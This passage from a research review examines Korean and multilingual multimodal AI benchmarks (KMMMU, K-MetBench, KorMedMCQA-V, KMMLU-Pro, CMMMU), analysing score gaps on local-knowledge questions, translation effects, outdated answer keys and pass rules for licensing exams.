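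Other questions in this group depend on an exact official rule. In one about hyphens in romanised Korean, the same model gave a broadly correct explanation of the rule but chose the wrong option, because it relied on what seemed plausible instead of the rule's precise condition.

Even Gemini 3 Pro scored only 27.2% on the general questions in KMMMU-Adv. There are just 38 of these questions, so the margin of error is about 14 points, but the result is still clearly below the model's overall score. The answer format may be partly responsible, since 34 of the 123 general questions in the full test are open-ended and hard to guess correctly.

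Lee and colleagues chose their arts and general examples from subjects where models did badly, and they don't report how common each type of error is. So the examples can't establish the paper's broader conclusion that key failures come less from shallow reasoning than from missing knowledge, wrong terms and undiscovered rules. A random sample of errors from the whole test, like the one Yue and colleagues took for MMMU, would be better evidence.

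## KMMMU-Local: questions that need Korean law, standards and institutions

Lee and colleagues labelled the 300 KMMMU questions that require knowledge of Korea, 8.65% of the test, and released them as a subset called KMMMU-Local. A question belongs in the subset if solving it depends on Korean laws, standards, institutions, geography, history, culture or official terms.

This definition covers both heritage and institutional knowledge, and the paper gives no separate counts for the two. Institutional knowledge is probably more common, because 82 of the questions are in law and ethics and 76 are in business and public administration. Another 44 are in engineering, where the answer may depend on a safety code or a national standard.

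Gemini 2.5 Flash assigned the labels. Lee and colleagues then checked every question it had marked as Korean-specific, to confirm that it needed Korean knowledge and wasn't just a general question written in Korean. They checked the unmarked questions only as part of a random sample of about 300, and they don't report how many Korean-specific ones the model had missed. If models do badly on the missed questions, which would be in the comparison group, that group's average falls and the gap looks smaller than it is.

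### A quarry permit and a small vehicle

One item shows a paragraph from the decree under Korea's Mountainous Districts Management Act, with two blanks to fill in. Both are conditions for a permit to extract soil and stone. The first is the steepest average slope the site may have, and the second is the steepest face a quarry for building stone may leave behind. The options combine either 45 or 35 degrees with either 1:0.5 or 1:0.4, and the correct answer is 35 degrees and 1:0.5.

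The ratios compare height with horizontal distance. A face at 1:0.5 rises one metre for every half metre it runs back, which makes an angle of about 63 degrees, while 1:0.4 makes about 68 degrees. The Korean government chose between the two by decree, so the answer can't be worked out from geometry. Even if a model reads every character correctly and can apply general knowledge of quarrying, it has to guess unless it has learned the decree.

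The other example involves a table and two legal categories of vehicle. As Lee and colleagues describe the law, a "small vehicle" has an engine of 1,000 to 1,600 cc, and a "passenger vehicle" is a car with up to 15 seats. A five-seat car with a 2,000 cc engine is therefore a passenger vehicle but not a small vehicle, and a reader can't infer the 1,600 cc limit from the ordinary meaning of "small". Qwen3-VL-235B Instruct read the table correctly but applied the standard for the wrong category. In its reasoning, it seems to have used one English expression for both Korean terms.

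Lee and colleagues classify this as a failure to recall institutional knowledge and match terms to categories. It may also be partly a language error, because the model could have known both Korean definitions and lost the distinction when it switched to English. The researchers inspected 25 wrong answers from this model and 25 from HyperCLOVAX-SEED-Vision-3B, a small Korean model, but don't report how many were of this kind.

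### Why small models show no deficit

The table shows percent accuracy on the 300 Korean-specific questions and on the other 3,166, and the gap between the two in percentage points. The adjusted gap compares questions within the same discipline.

| Model | Korean-specific | Other | Gap | Adjusted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-235B Instruct | 27.1 | 40.6 | −13.5 | −13.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B Thinking | 30.2 | 43.2 | −13.0 | −11.2 |
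| Llama 4 Maverick | 28.4 | 40.0 | −11.5 | −12.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B Thinking | 28.3 | 38.7 | −10.4 | −10.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B Instruct | 22.0 | 30.2 | −8.2 | −6.0 |
| VARCO-VISION-2.0-14B | 26.1 | 27.7 | −1.6 | −4.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B Instruct | 27.1 | 24.3 | +2.8 | +4.0 |
| HyperCLOVAX-SEED-Vision-3B | 24.2 | 17.6 | +6.7 | +5.2 |

All 11 models in the comparison scored between 22.0% and 30.2% on the Korean-specific questions, where guessing among four options would give 25%. The gap therefore depends almost entirely on how well a model does on the other questions. Lee and colleagues read the positive gap for HyperCLOVAX as a sign that a Korean focus helps in some cases, but Qwen3-VL-8B has a positive gap without such a focus. A simpler explanation is that small models had no room to do worse on the Korean-specific questions.

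Qwen3-VL-235B Instruct scores 27.1%, which would fall to about 3% after correcting for guessing if all 300 questions had four options. The corrected score is probably a little higher because some questions are harder to guess, but the model evidently could answer very few of these questions without guessing. In a direct comparison, it answered 83 of the 300 correctly and HyperCLOVAX answered 72. On the full test, Qwen, the larger model, scores more than twice as high as HyperCLOVAX.

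Lee and colleagues conclude that general reasoning ability helps only a little on Korean-specific questions. Results from the Thinking versions of Qwen3-VL don't clearly support this. At 235 billion parameters, the Thinking version beat the Instruct version by 3.1 points on the Korean-specific questions and 2.6 on the others. At 32 billion, it gained 2.1 points on both. These differences are well within the noise, but they don't suggest that longer reasoning helped less on the Korean-specific questions.

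Korean-specific questions were also more likely to be in KMMMU-Adv, the harder subset of questions that three baseline models all failed. It contains 76 of the 300 Korean-specific questions (25%), compared with 17% of the other questions.

The leading closed models do better. GPT-5 scored 42.5% and Gemini 3 Flash 58.0% on 200 Korean-specific questions. Nobody has published their scores on the rest of the test, so the size of the gap between the two parts is unknown.

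### The same low scores in almost every discipline

Lee and colleagues break down the gap for Qwen3-VL-235B Instruct by discipline. The last column is each discipline's contribution to the adjusted gap.

| Discipline | Korean-specific questions | Accuracy on these | Accuracy on others | Gap | Share of full test | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business and public administration | 76 | 23.2 | 69.5 | −46.2 | 8.7% | −4.0 |
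| Law and ethics | 82 | 27.6 | 65.2 | −37.5 | 3.0% | −1.1 |
| Arts and design | 1 | 0.0 | 25.6 | −25.6 | 2.3% | −0.6 |
| Natural sciences | 31 | 17.2 | 42.4 | −25.1 | 23.7% | −6.0 |
| Computer science and IT | 16 | 14.6 | 38.6 | −24.1 | 9.3% | −2.3 |
| General | 28 | 21.4 | 25.6 | −4.2 | 3.5% | −0.1 |
| Mathematics and statistics | 6 | 50.0 | 53.1 | −3.1 | 6.5% | −0.2 |
| Engineering | 44 | 31.1 | 31.4 | −0.3 | 35.5% | −0.1 |
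| Social sciences | 16 | 66.7 | 52.9 | +13.7 | 7.3% | +1.0 |

The model's accuracy on Korean-specific questions is low in both engineering (31.1%) and business and public administration (23.2%). Its accuracy on the other questions is 31.4% in engineering and 69.5% in business, so the gap is 0.3 points in engineering and 46.2 points in business. The small engineering gap is no evidence that the model knows Korean technical standards, because its accuracy on engineering as a whole was not far above guessing and a lack of local knowledge could hardly lower it further.

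KMMMU removed every question that any of four models had answered correctly, which probably widens the gap in business and law. Another model may well answer a question that all four missed through calculation errors, but it will probably also miss one that they failed because it depends on an obscure Korean rule. That would explain why Qwen3-VL-235B Instruct answered 69.5% of the other business questions correctly even though the four filtering models had failed all of them. The gap might be considerably smaller on the original exams.

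Social sciences is the exception, with a score of 66.7% on the Korean-specific questions. These questions may include more geography and history, which would fit the high scores on Japanese heritage in JMMMU-Pro. But there are only 16 of them, and the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from −7.0 to +32.8 points.

### How 31 science questions shape the adjusted gap

Korean-specific questions are unevenly spread across disciplines, so a raw comparison mixes the effect of local knowledge with the effect of subject. To separate the two, Lee and colleagues calculate a standardised gap. They take the gap within each discipline and weight it by that discipline's share of the full test:

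standardised gap = Σ (N_d / N) × (L_d − O_d)

Here N_d is the number of questions in discipline d and N is the total of 3,466. L_d is the accuracy on the discipline's Korean-specific questions, and O_d the accuracy on its other questions. For natural sciences, which has 823 questions in this breakdown, the term is

(823 / 3,466) × (−25.1) = −6.0

Adding up the nine terms in the order of the table gives

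−4.0 − 1.1 − 0.6 − 6.0 − 2.3 − 0.1 − 0.2 − 0.1 + 1.0 = −13.4

Natural sciences contributes more than any other discipline, although it has only 31 Korean-specific questions. Business and law together have 158 and contribute 5.2 points. The single question in arts and design, which the model got wrong, contributes more than half as much as all 82 questions in law.

The result is therefore sensitive to a few answers. Three more correct answers among the 31 science questions would shrink the standardised gap by 2.3 points, while three more in law would shrink it by 0.1. Lee and colleagues repeatedly resampled the questions and estimated a confidence interval of −19.3 to −7.4, so the gap is very unlikely to be zero, but its size is uncertain.

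Lee and colleagues also conclude that the deficit is concentrated in business and law. The gaps within individual disciplines support this, although the comparison in law rests on only 22 other questions. The standardised figure doesn't show it, since most of that figure comes from other disciplines.

A different weighting would fit the claim better. The standardised gap is the gap one would expect if Korean-specific questions were spread over the disciplines like the test as a whole, with more than a third of them in engineering. But they aren't, and there is no obvious reason why they should be. Weighting each discipline by its number of Korean-specific questions instead gives

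Σ (n_d / 300) × (L_d − O_d) = −25.7

where n_d is that number. In other words, the model scored 25.7 points lower on these 300 questions than one would expect from its accuracy on other questions in the same disciplines. Business and law account for 22.0 of these points, or about 85%.

This is almost twice the raw gap of 13.5. The raw comparison understates the gap because engineering and natural sciences, where the model did badly, make up most of the other questions. The standardised gap is almost the same as the raw one only because of a coincidence in the weights, so the similarity doesn't show that the mix of disciplines hardly matters.

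### Asking the same questions in English

Lee and colleagues tested whether models fail these questions because they read Korean badly or because they lack the knowledge. They translated the text and options of 200 Korean-specific questions into English and left the images in Korean. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 42.5% to 29.0%, and Gemini 3 Flash's fell from 58.0% to 40.0%.

| Result | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Flash |
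|---|---|---|
| Correct in both languages | 52 | 78 |
| Correct only in Korean | 33 | 38 |
| Correct only in English | 6 | 2 |
| Wrong in both languages | 109 | 82 |

Lee and colleagues checked the difference with an exact McNemar test, which compares two sets of results on the same questions. The test excludes questions with the same outcome in both languages, since these don't favour either one. That leaves 39 questions for GPT-5, which got 33 right only in Korean and 6 only in English.

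If the language made no difference, each of the 39 would be as likely to fall on one side as the other, like the toss of a fair coin. The p-value is the probability of a split at least as uneven as 33 to 6, in either direction:

p = 2 × [C(39,0) + C(39,1) + … + C(39,6)] / 2³⁹ = 0.000014

C(39,k) is the number of ways to choose k questions out of 39. The resulting probability is about 1 in 70,000. For Gemini 3 Flash, the same calculation with a split of 38 to 2 gives about 1 in 670 million, so chance is very unlikely to explain either drop.

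### Knowledge or language

Lee and colleagues conclude that the deficit comes from a lack of localised knowledge rather than trouble processing Korean. Their argument against language processing is sound. If trouble reading Korean were the main obstacle, English questions should have been easier, but they were clearly harder.

But a lack of knowledge alone doesn't explain the drop either. Both versions of a question require the same fact, so a model should get both right or both wrong, depending on whether it has that fact. GPT-5 answered 85 questions correctly in Korean but missed 33 of them in the other version, so it evidently reached those 33 answers in some way that depended on the Korean wording.

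Perhaps the official term works as a cue. Korean legal texts repeat a term in the same form every time, so a model may recall the rule when given that term but not when given an English paraphrase. The image also still has Korean labels, so the model has to match an English option to a Korean heading in a table, which the original version doesn't require. Translation can also make a question unanswerable. If a translator wrote "passenger car" for both of the vehicle categories above, even a model that knew the rule couldn't tell them apart. The paper doesn't say who made or checked the translations.

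Lee and colleagues themselves mention the loss of official terms and of the link to the image, and they present it as support for their conclusion. It seems to me more natural to say that knowledge and language are hard to separate in these questions.

 

The gaps between disciplines are better evidence that knowledge affects scores. The other 3,166 questions are also in Korean, so a general weakness in Korean would lower scores on both groups. The evidence isn't conclusive, because legal and administrative Korean may be harder to read than the Korean of a statistics problem. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their analyses don't fully separate the effects of language, subject difficulty, visual complexity and local knowledge, which often occur together.

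The gaps also come from open-weight models such as Qwen3-VL, while the translation test used GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5's better results in Korean therefore don't rule out that Qwen3-VL-235B has trouble with the language, and the vehicle example suggests that it sometimes does.

Lee and colleagues also report no control group, such as the general questions Zhang and colleagues used to compare 13 languages. They seem to have translated some general questions, since they describe removing them from the set, but they don't report the results. If GPT-5 also lost 13 points on those, the drop would probably come from the translation or the mismatch with the image and have little to do with Korean institutions.

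### Old exams and current law

Some questions in KMMMU are up to 15 years old. If a rule has changed since the exam, a model that gives the current answer gets no credit. KMMMU's filter tends to keep such questions.

The decree behind the quarry question is an example of such changes. Its Annex 8 sets the conditions for quarrying, including the limit on the cut face. *Analysis of Fulfillment Status on Environment · Landscape Damage Reduction* (Park, Kim and Bae, 2017), a survey of 54 Korean quarries, notes that some of these conditions apply only to applications made since 22 May 2012. One of them, which a 2011 exam could not have tested, is a requirement to screen processing plants from roads and houses.

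The government has kept changing the decree. An amendment let local governments raise the slope limit for converting mountain land to other uses from 25 degrees to as much as 30, according to Asia Business Daily's *Korea Forest Service "Easing Mountain Land Conversion Permit Standards"*. A permit for stone dug up as a by-product of other work needs no local committee review if the volume is below 100,000 cubic metres. A draft from the Ministry of Agriculture, Food and Rural Affairs, *산지관리법 시행령 일부개정령안* (2025), would raise that threshold to 200,000, which would change the correct answer to a multiple-choice question about it.

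Neither change affects the two limits in the quarry question, so neither is evidence that its key is out of date. Such changes are still a reason to check keys copied from old exams against the current text of the law. Lee and colleagues compared the keys with the exam papers, which would not reveal later changes.

It is unknown how many of the 300 keys are outdated. *Vietnamese Legal Ontology* (2026), which links published answers to legal questions with the provisions they cite, found that a third of the answers cite a law no longer in force. That figure can't be applied to Korea, and an answer may still be correct if the new law keeps the same rule. Still, it suggests that more than a handful of the keys could be outdated.

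The raw gap of 13.5 points for Qwen3-VL-235B Instruct corresponds to about 40 of the 300 questions. If 40 answer keys were outdated and the model gave the current answer every time, they would account for the whole gap. This is an extreme case, since a model that knew current law that well should have done much better on the other 260 questions. Outdated keys may explain a few points, but probably not most of the gap.

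Adding the exam date to each KMMMU question would be a partial fix. Lee and colleagues already used exam names and years in their test for memorisation, so the dates should be available.

A question that specifies a date is fairer, but harder in one respect, because the model must also know which version of the law applies. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (2026) distinguishes this from knowing what each version says. In one of its examples, China's current Civil Code lets the children of a sibling who died earlier inherit in that sibling's place, while the corresponding article of the earlier Succession Law covered only the descendants of a child who died earlier. A model could state both rules correctly and still apply the wrong one to a nephew's claim.

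### Looking up the law

A person who needed the quarry limits for work would look them up, and so could a model with a search tool. Lee and colleagues tested models without search tools and note that retrieval (finding relevant documents and adding them to the prompt) could change the scores, but no published result seems to show by how much.

Retrieval should work well for the quarry question because the image contains most of the regulation's wording. A search for one of its sentences would probably find the provision with the blanks filled in. The search would need to cover annexes to decrees as well as the main text of laws.

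*KoBLEX* (2025), a text benchmark of Korean legal questions, has a database of 608 statutes split into about 233,544 paragraphs. One program finds paragraphs that share words with the question, a second ranks them by relevance, and a language model uses the result to write an answer. A question can require several provisions, so finding one relevant paragraph may not be enough.

The vehicle question would be harder, because a model that had merged the two categories into one English expression might search for the wrong term and find a real definition that didn't apply. For questions about a drawing, the model would first have to work out which rule applies.

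Some indirect evidence suggests that Qwen3-VL-235B Instruct can apply a rule when the question provides it. The model scored 65.2% on the 22 law and ethics questions that need no Korean knowledge, against 27.6% on the Korean-specific ones. The civil service aptitude test often quotes a legal provision and asks candidates to apply it to a case, and the 22 may include such questions. The evidence is weak because there are so few questions and we don't know how many of them quote the law.

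Retrieval can also make answers worse when the documents are outdated. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) describes the Stale-Document Poisoning experiment, in which outdated documents overturned answers that a model had got right. Stating when the old evidence stopped applying helped larger models. Models are also unreliable at reconstructing the right version of a statute from a list of amendments. In other work the paper cites, models that had to write an amendment into a statute produced the exact text 50% of the time, and 21% of the time for a chain of amendments.

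A better approach is to store each provision with the dates between which it was in force. *Can LLMs Time Travel?* (2026) does this for 13 versions of three Chinese procedural and criminal laws from 2000 to 2025, and tests search agents on them. For rules that changed after a model's training ended, looking them up is the only reliable option. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) builds German questions about such rules by pairing a new version of a provision with the previous one and setting the facts of the case after the change.

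KMMMU often poses the opposite problem, because the exam may be older than the law the model finds. A search tool that returned only current provisions, as the KoBLEX database does, could lower a model's score while improving its advice to practitioners, because answers that are correct under current law would be marked wrong against an outdated answer key.

To reduce several of these uncertainties, researchers could give the model the relevant provision with each question, in the version in force on the exam date, instead of relying on search. If GPT-5 then answered most of the 109 questions it had failed in both languages, missing knowledge was the main obstacle. Researchers could check the questions it still failed for misread images, faulty reasoning and wrong answer keys.

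## Professional exams and comparison with human candidates

A score on a filtered test such as KMMMU can rank models, but it doesn't show whether any of them would pass an exam. Tests built from one occupation's exams can show this, because those exams have a pass mark. Some also have published results for human candidates. Most of the Korean licensing exams in this section require 60% overall and at least 40% in every subject.

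### The average candidate and the pass mark

KMMLU is a text-only collection of 35,030 Korean exam questions. Son and colleagues report that human candidates averaged 62.6% and that the pass mark was 80%, so a model scoring 70% would beat the average candidate but still fail. However, the 80% mark can't apply to every exam, because KMMLU includes the qualifying exam for Korean weather forecasters, which has a pass mark of 60%.

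The KMMLU model scores that Son and colleagues published in early 2024 are now out of date. In *From KMMLU-Redux to KMMLU-Pro*, Hong, Kim and colleagues (2025) report that OpenAI's o1 scored 81.1% on KMMLU-Redux, a corrected selection of KMMLU's harder exams. They also used GPT-4o to look for defects in KMMLU's test questions, and it flagged 7.7% of them, including some that gave away the answer.

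### A test for Korean weather forecasters

For *K-MetBench*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026) collected 2,500 questions from 25 sittings of the forecasters' exam between 2003 and 2022. The exam board reuses questions, so only 1,774 remained after the team removed duplicates. To make memorised answers less useful, they shuffled the four options and had Gemini 2.5 Pro reword the questions.

K-MetBench tests chart reading with 82 questions that include weather maps, diagrams or other figures. It tests reasoning with 141 questions that have a reference explanation checked by two meteorology experts, and knowledge of Korea with 73 questions that depend on the country's geography, climate or regulations. Every question belongs to one of the exam's five subjects (forecasting, observation, atmospheric dynamics, climatology and atmospheric physics), so the results also show which subjects a model is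 weak in.

One question is to name the type of inversion shown in a chart of temperature against height. Air normally gets colder with height, but in an inversion layer it gets warmer. The inversion in the chart is shallow, starts at the ground and weakens higher up. An inversion caused by sinking air under high pressure would start well above the ground. An inversion at a weather front would slope along the front, and one caused by turbulence would sit on top of the mixed air that forms during the day. That leaves a radiation inversion, which forms at night when the ground loses heat and cools the air just above it.

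The table gives accuracy in percent. The last column is the score for written explanations, from 4 to 20.

| Model | All | Text only | With image | Korea-specific | Explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7 | 94.6 | 75.6 | 90.4 | 18.0 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 87.8 | 90.6 | 29.3 | 80.8 | 17.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 77.6 | 79.0 | 50.0 | 75.3 | 17.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B Thinking | 84.4 | 86.2 | 48.8 | 72.6 | 17.2 |
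| Qwen3-VL-235B Instruct | 72.4 | 73.8 | 45.1 | 74.0 | 15.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B Instruct | 51.0 | 51.1 | 48.8 | 46.6 | 11.6 |
| A.X-4.0 (Korean, text only) | 76.1 | 76.1 | – | 78.9 | 15.5 |
| VARCO-VISION-2.0-14B (Korean) | 58.7 | 59.5 | 42.7 | 57.5 | 11.2 |

### Larger models did not read the charts better

Models scored 18.6 points lower on average on the image questions than on the text questions. The mix of subjects doesn't explain the gap. Gemini 3 Pro scored 75.6% on the image questions, but would have scored 93.6% if it had matched its average for each subject.

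The Qwen3-VL models show the problem most clearly. The 4-billion-parameter Instruct version answered 51.1% of the text questions correctly and the 235-billion Thinking version answered 86.2%, but both got 40 of the 82 image questions right. All ten Qwen3-VL models in the study scored between 39% and 51% on the image questions. With 82 questions, the margin of error is about 11 points, which could hide a modest improvement but not one as large as the 35-point gain on text. More knowledge and longer reasoning evidently don't help much if a model can't extract the right information from a chart.

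Kim and colleagues say surface weather maps and Skew-T diagrams, which plot temperature and humidity against height, were the most difficult. They don't count errors by type, so it's unclear how often a model misread a line and how often it read the line correctly but didn't know what it meant.

GPT-5.2 Thinking's 29.3% needs a different explanation, because the same model scored 50.0% with thinking turned off. Kim and colleagues treat the low score as part of the gap between text and images. I suspect a technical fault, since they counted any reply in the wrong format as an error, but they report nothing that would confirm or rule this out.

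### Marking the explanation as well as the answer

One of the reasoning questions is about the geostrophic wind, the wind that results when the pressure force and the effect of the Earth's rotation balance. Its speed is

V = |∇p| / (ρf), with f = 2Ω sin φ

where |∇p| is the pressure gradient, ρ the air density, Ω the Earth's rate of rotation and φ the latitude. The question holds the gradient and the density constant and asks what determines the speed. Only f can still change, and it grows with latitude, so the wind gets weaker towards the poles. InternVL3.5-8B answered that the wind gets stronger as pressure rises. It had confused pressure with the pressure gradient, and it called the geostrophic wind by a Korean term that doesn't exist.

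Gemini 2.5 Pro marked such explanations for accuracy, logic, depth and clarity, with up to five points for each. On 100 explanations, its marks agreed well with those of the two experts (Krippendorff's α was 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The reference explanations are a weaker part of the study because GPT-5 drafted them, and the team reran it after wrong answers until it reached the right one. The experts revised 19 of the 142 drafts.

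Kim and colleagues conclude that models often give correct answers with poor reasons. The two replies they print side by side don't show this, because the poor explanation comes with a wrong answer and the good one with a right answer. Across models, explanation scores closely follow accuracy, with a correlation of 0.96. GPT-5.2 is an exception, since its explanations were equally good with and without thinking, although its accuracy differed by 10 points. The standard prompt for the main test asked for only the option number, so a model without a thinking mode could not write out any reasoning before answering. This probably explains part of the advantage of Thinking models on this test.

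The experts also found that one of the 142 questions they reviewed was unsolvable and that three had faulty options or more than one right answer. At that rate, the unreviewed questions would include about 46 more faulty ones. Gemini 3 Pro made only about 112 errors, so its real accuracy may be a percentage point or two higher.

### Do Korean models know Korean weather better?

The K-MetBench abstract reports that Korean models beat much larger global models on local questions. This holds only among open-weight models, since Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 Thinking scored higher than A.X-4.0, the best Korean model.

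A.X-4.0 answered 56 of 71 local questions correctly, and Qwen3-VL-235B Thinking answered 53 of 73, including two questions with images that A.X-4.0 skipped. The 6-point gap is smaller than its margin of error, which is about 14 points if the scores are independent. Kim and colleagues defend the result by calculating that someone would have to delete 18 carefully chosen questions to reverse the order. This seems inconsistent with the scores, because deleting six questions that only A.X-4.0 got right should be enough.

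Comparing the two kinds of question gives better evidence. Qwen led A.X-4.0 by 10 points on the text questions overall but trailed it by 6 on the local ones. This 16-point swing is probably more than noise, so Korean training seems to have helped.

Qwen3-VL-235B Instruct did slightly better on K-MetBench's local questions than on the test as a whole, although it had a 13-point deficit on KMMMU's Korea-specific questions. One reason may be that 50 of the 73 local questions are about climatology, and people write about Korea's climate in many languages. One typical question is about which high-pressure systems bring which weather to Korea. Another has a graph of the yearly water balance of a place in Korea, and the candidate has to say what one part of it means, which a student from any country could do. A second possible reason is that K-MetBench kept its easy questions, while KMMMU's filter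 removed easy questions from that test.

### The Korean medical licensing exam

Results with images look very different in medicine. *KorMedMCQA-V* (Choi, Bae and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,534 five-option questions with 2,043 images, taken from licensing exams for doctors held between 2012 and 2023. The images include X-rays, CT scans, ECGs and photographs of patients, and about 30% of the questions have more than one image.

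Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash both scored 96.9%, and GPT-5 scored 93.9%. The best open-weight model, Qwen3-VL-32B Thinking, reached 83.7%. VARCO-VISION-2.0-14B scored highest among the Korean-specialised models, with 43.2%. This was about the same as the much smaller general-purpose model InternVL3.5-4B and 10 points below InternVL3.5-14B.

In one question, a 67-year-old man has had a sudden, severe headache for six hours, with a stiff neck and vomiting. The examiners ask for a diagnosis from a CT scan of his brain. His symptoms suggest a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain), which is one of the five options. But all five are types of bleeding inside the skull, and a doctor would need the scan to tell them apart with confidence.

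Questions with images were only slightly harder for the models than those without. Choi and colleagues combined the image questions from 2022 and 2023 with text-only questions from the same exams, and the 51 models averaged 4.0 and 1.8 points lower on the questions with images. With size and reasoning, Qwen3-VL models' scores on the medical images rose from 45.7% to 83.7%, while their scores on weather charts barely changed. Medical photographs and scans may be more common in training data than weather charts. But a patient's history also gives a model a lot of information, and Choi and colleagues report no test with the images withheld, which would show how much of the score comes from the text.

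### Failing on 20 questions

Choi and colleagues applied the official pass rule to the combined exams. Fifteen of the 51 models passed in 2022 and 20 in 2023. All five closed models passed in both years, and none of the five Korean-specialised models passed in either year.

Many models failed because of the first 20 questions, which count as a separate section with its own 40% minimum. In recent exams, this section has normally covered health and medical law. On the 2022 exam, Qwen3-VL-30B Instruct scored 68.4% overall but 38.3% on these questions, so it failed. Qwen3-VL-32B Thinking scored 87.6% on the next 59 questions and 48.3% on the first 20, enough to pass. Gemini 3 Pro got 19 of the 20 right on both years' exams.

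Because the section has only 20 questions, whether a model passes depends partly on luck. A model that answers 45% of such questions correctly in the long run would get fewer than eight right about a quarter of the time. The difference between 15 and 20 passes is therefore weak evidence that the 2023 exam was easier.

### Medicine travels better than law

KMMLU-Pro shows the same pattern across 14 professions. Hong and colleagues took 2,822 text-only questions from licensing exams for doctors, pharmacists, lawyers, accountants and others, and applied the official pass rules as far as they could. Their scores are from mid-2025, so they are also out of date, but the differences between professions are still informative. Many models passed the medical exams but failed those in law and tax. None passed the exam for judicial scriveners, who prepare legal documents, or the one for public accountants.

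Three models scored over 85% on the pharmacists' exam but still failed because they scored too low in its law subject. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking passed 12 of the 14 exams, while o1 passed 10 despite having a slightly higher average.

Hong and colleagues also compared four models on KMMLU-Pro and on a Korean translation of MMLU. Scores on the two benchmarks were similar in medicine and much further apart in law. They argue that medical knowledge is largely the same everywhere, while the translated law questions test American law. This explanation is plausible and fits the failures in pharmacy law, but the comparison can't separate the effect of local knowledge from that of difficulty, because Korean law exams may be harder than MMLU's law questions.

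Longer reasoning produced only trivial gains on the judicial scriveners' exam, while it helped many models with the accountants' exam, which involves more calculation.

### Comparing mistakes with those of 900,000 pupils

A pass mark depends only on the total score. Two candidates with 60% may have failed completely different questions, and a model may fail questions that nearly every person gets right. *Human-Grounded Multimodal Benchmark with 900K-Scale Aggregated Student Response Distributions* (Takami, Tateisi and colleagues, 2026) compares models with students question by question, using Japan's national assessment of 14- and 15-year-olds. The material is at school level, but the method would also work for a professional exam.

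The official reports list the share of the 928,509 pupils who gave each type of answer to each of the 44 questions. For the 20 multiple-choice questions, Takami and colleagues show each model's results in a grid, with the share of pupils who answered correctly in the last row. On three science questions that many pupils got wrong, some models were right and others wrong. The researchers attribute this to differences in how well the models read diagrams and scales, but there could be other reasons.

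The contrast is clearer on the open questions. Pupils did best in Japanese, with 71.2%, and worse in science, with 57.7%. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 90% in science and 25% in Japanese, and no model scored above 37.5% in Japanese. Every model failed to write a dictated kanji character. Japanese had only four open questions, so the exact figures mean little, but a total across subjects would have hidden this reversal.

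The grid records only right and wrong. The pupils' data would also allow a comparison of *which* wrong answers people and models give, which Takami and colleagues leave to future work. One simple measure is

d = ½ Σ |p_i − m_i|

where p_i is the share of pupils who gave answer i and m_i is the share of a model's repeated attempts that did. The result is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. Suppose that 50% of pupils choose the correct answer A, 40% choose B and 10% choose C. A model that picks A twice and B eight times in ten attempts has a distance of 0.4. If it picks C instead of B, the distance is 0.7. Both models score 20%, but the first one makes a mistake that a teacher would recognise.

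### What a pass shows about the job

A high score on a recent exam is good evidence that a model knows much of what the profession expects its members to know. But a model that scores below 40% in pharmacy law, for example, shouldn't advise pharmacists on that subject, whatever its overall score.

A model can pass a professional exam without being able to do the job, because strengths in one area can make up for weaknesses in another. GPT-5.2 Thinking could have answered every chart question in K-MetBench wrong and still scored 86%, far above the pass mark. Reading charts is a central part of a forecaster's job, but only Gemini 3 Pro reached 60% on those questions.

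The pass mark was also meant for people who have already trained. Candidates for the technical qualifications in KMMLU-Redux need a bachelor's degree or at least nine years of experience in the field, and the exam is a final check on top of that training. A model that scores 60% has met the exam requirement but not the requirement for a degree or experience.

Another difference is that human candidates see the questions for the first time, while many of these exams were public before the models' training ended. Hong and colleagues use the latest exams and plan yearly updates to reduce this problem.

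The benchmarks also leave out parts of the exams and of professional work. KMMLU-Pro has no images or essays, and Choi and colleagues dropped the medical questions with eight to ten options. *KLEAR* (2026) examines how far the questions in KMMLU-Pro and KMMLU-Redux require recalling a rule and how far they require applying it. Kim and colleagues point out that their charts are single snapshots, whereas forecasters follow radar and satellite images as the weather develops. A more direct test would give a model those images as they arrive, then compare its forecasts and those of working forecasters with the actual weather.

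## Tests in Chinese and in many languages at once

JMMMU's hand-checked translations and KMMMU's Korean exam questions each took a great deal of work to cover one language. Four other benchmarks that go beyond English got their questions in different ways. *CMMMU* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2024) covers MMMU's subjects with newly collected questions in Chinese. *Pangea* (Yue, Song and colleagues, 2024) introduces xMMMU, a set of 300 MMMU questions that GPT-4o translated into six languages. *Kaleidoscope* (Salazar, Fernández Burda and colleagues, 2025) contains exam questions in their original languages. *CVQA* (Romero, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) contains questions that people in 30 countries wrote about local photographs.

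| Benchmark | Questions | Languages | Who wrote and checked them | Best score at release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMMMU | 12,012 | Chinese | Students and graduates took them from books and websites; an author checked each | GPT-4V, 43.7% |
| xMMMU | 300 per language | Six, plus English | GPT-4o translated MMMU validation questions | GPT-4o, 58.3% outside English |
| Kaleidoscope | 20,911 | 18 | Examiners wrote them; volunteers collected them and two annotators approved each exam | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 62.9% |
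| CVQA | 10,374 | 31, each with an English translation | Fluent speakers wrote them; a second speaker checked each | GPT-4o, 75.4% in English and 74.3% in local languages |

These scores are from 2023 and 2024 models, and current models almost certainly do much better. When Yue, Song and colleagues tested GPT-4o on CVQA a few months later, it scored 79.1% in English and 79.4% in local languages. Gemini 3 Pro has since scored above 90% on the corrected Japanese part of CVQA.

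### MMMU's subjects in Chinese

CMMMU's organisers found at least 20 books or websites for each of its 30 subjects. They told annotators to skip questions that didn't need the picture or any expert knowledge. They then dropped every question that GPT-4 and three small text-only models all solved without the image. This filter is weak, because a question that GPT-4 could answer from the text stayed in if any of the small models failed it.

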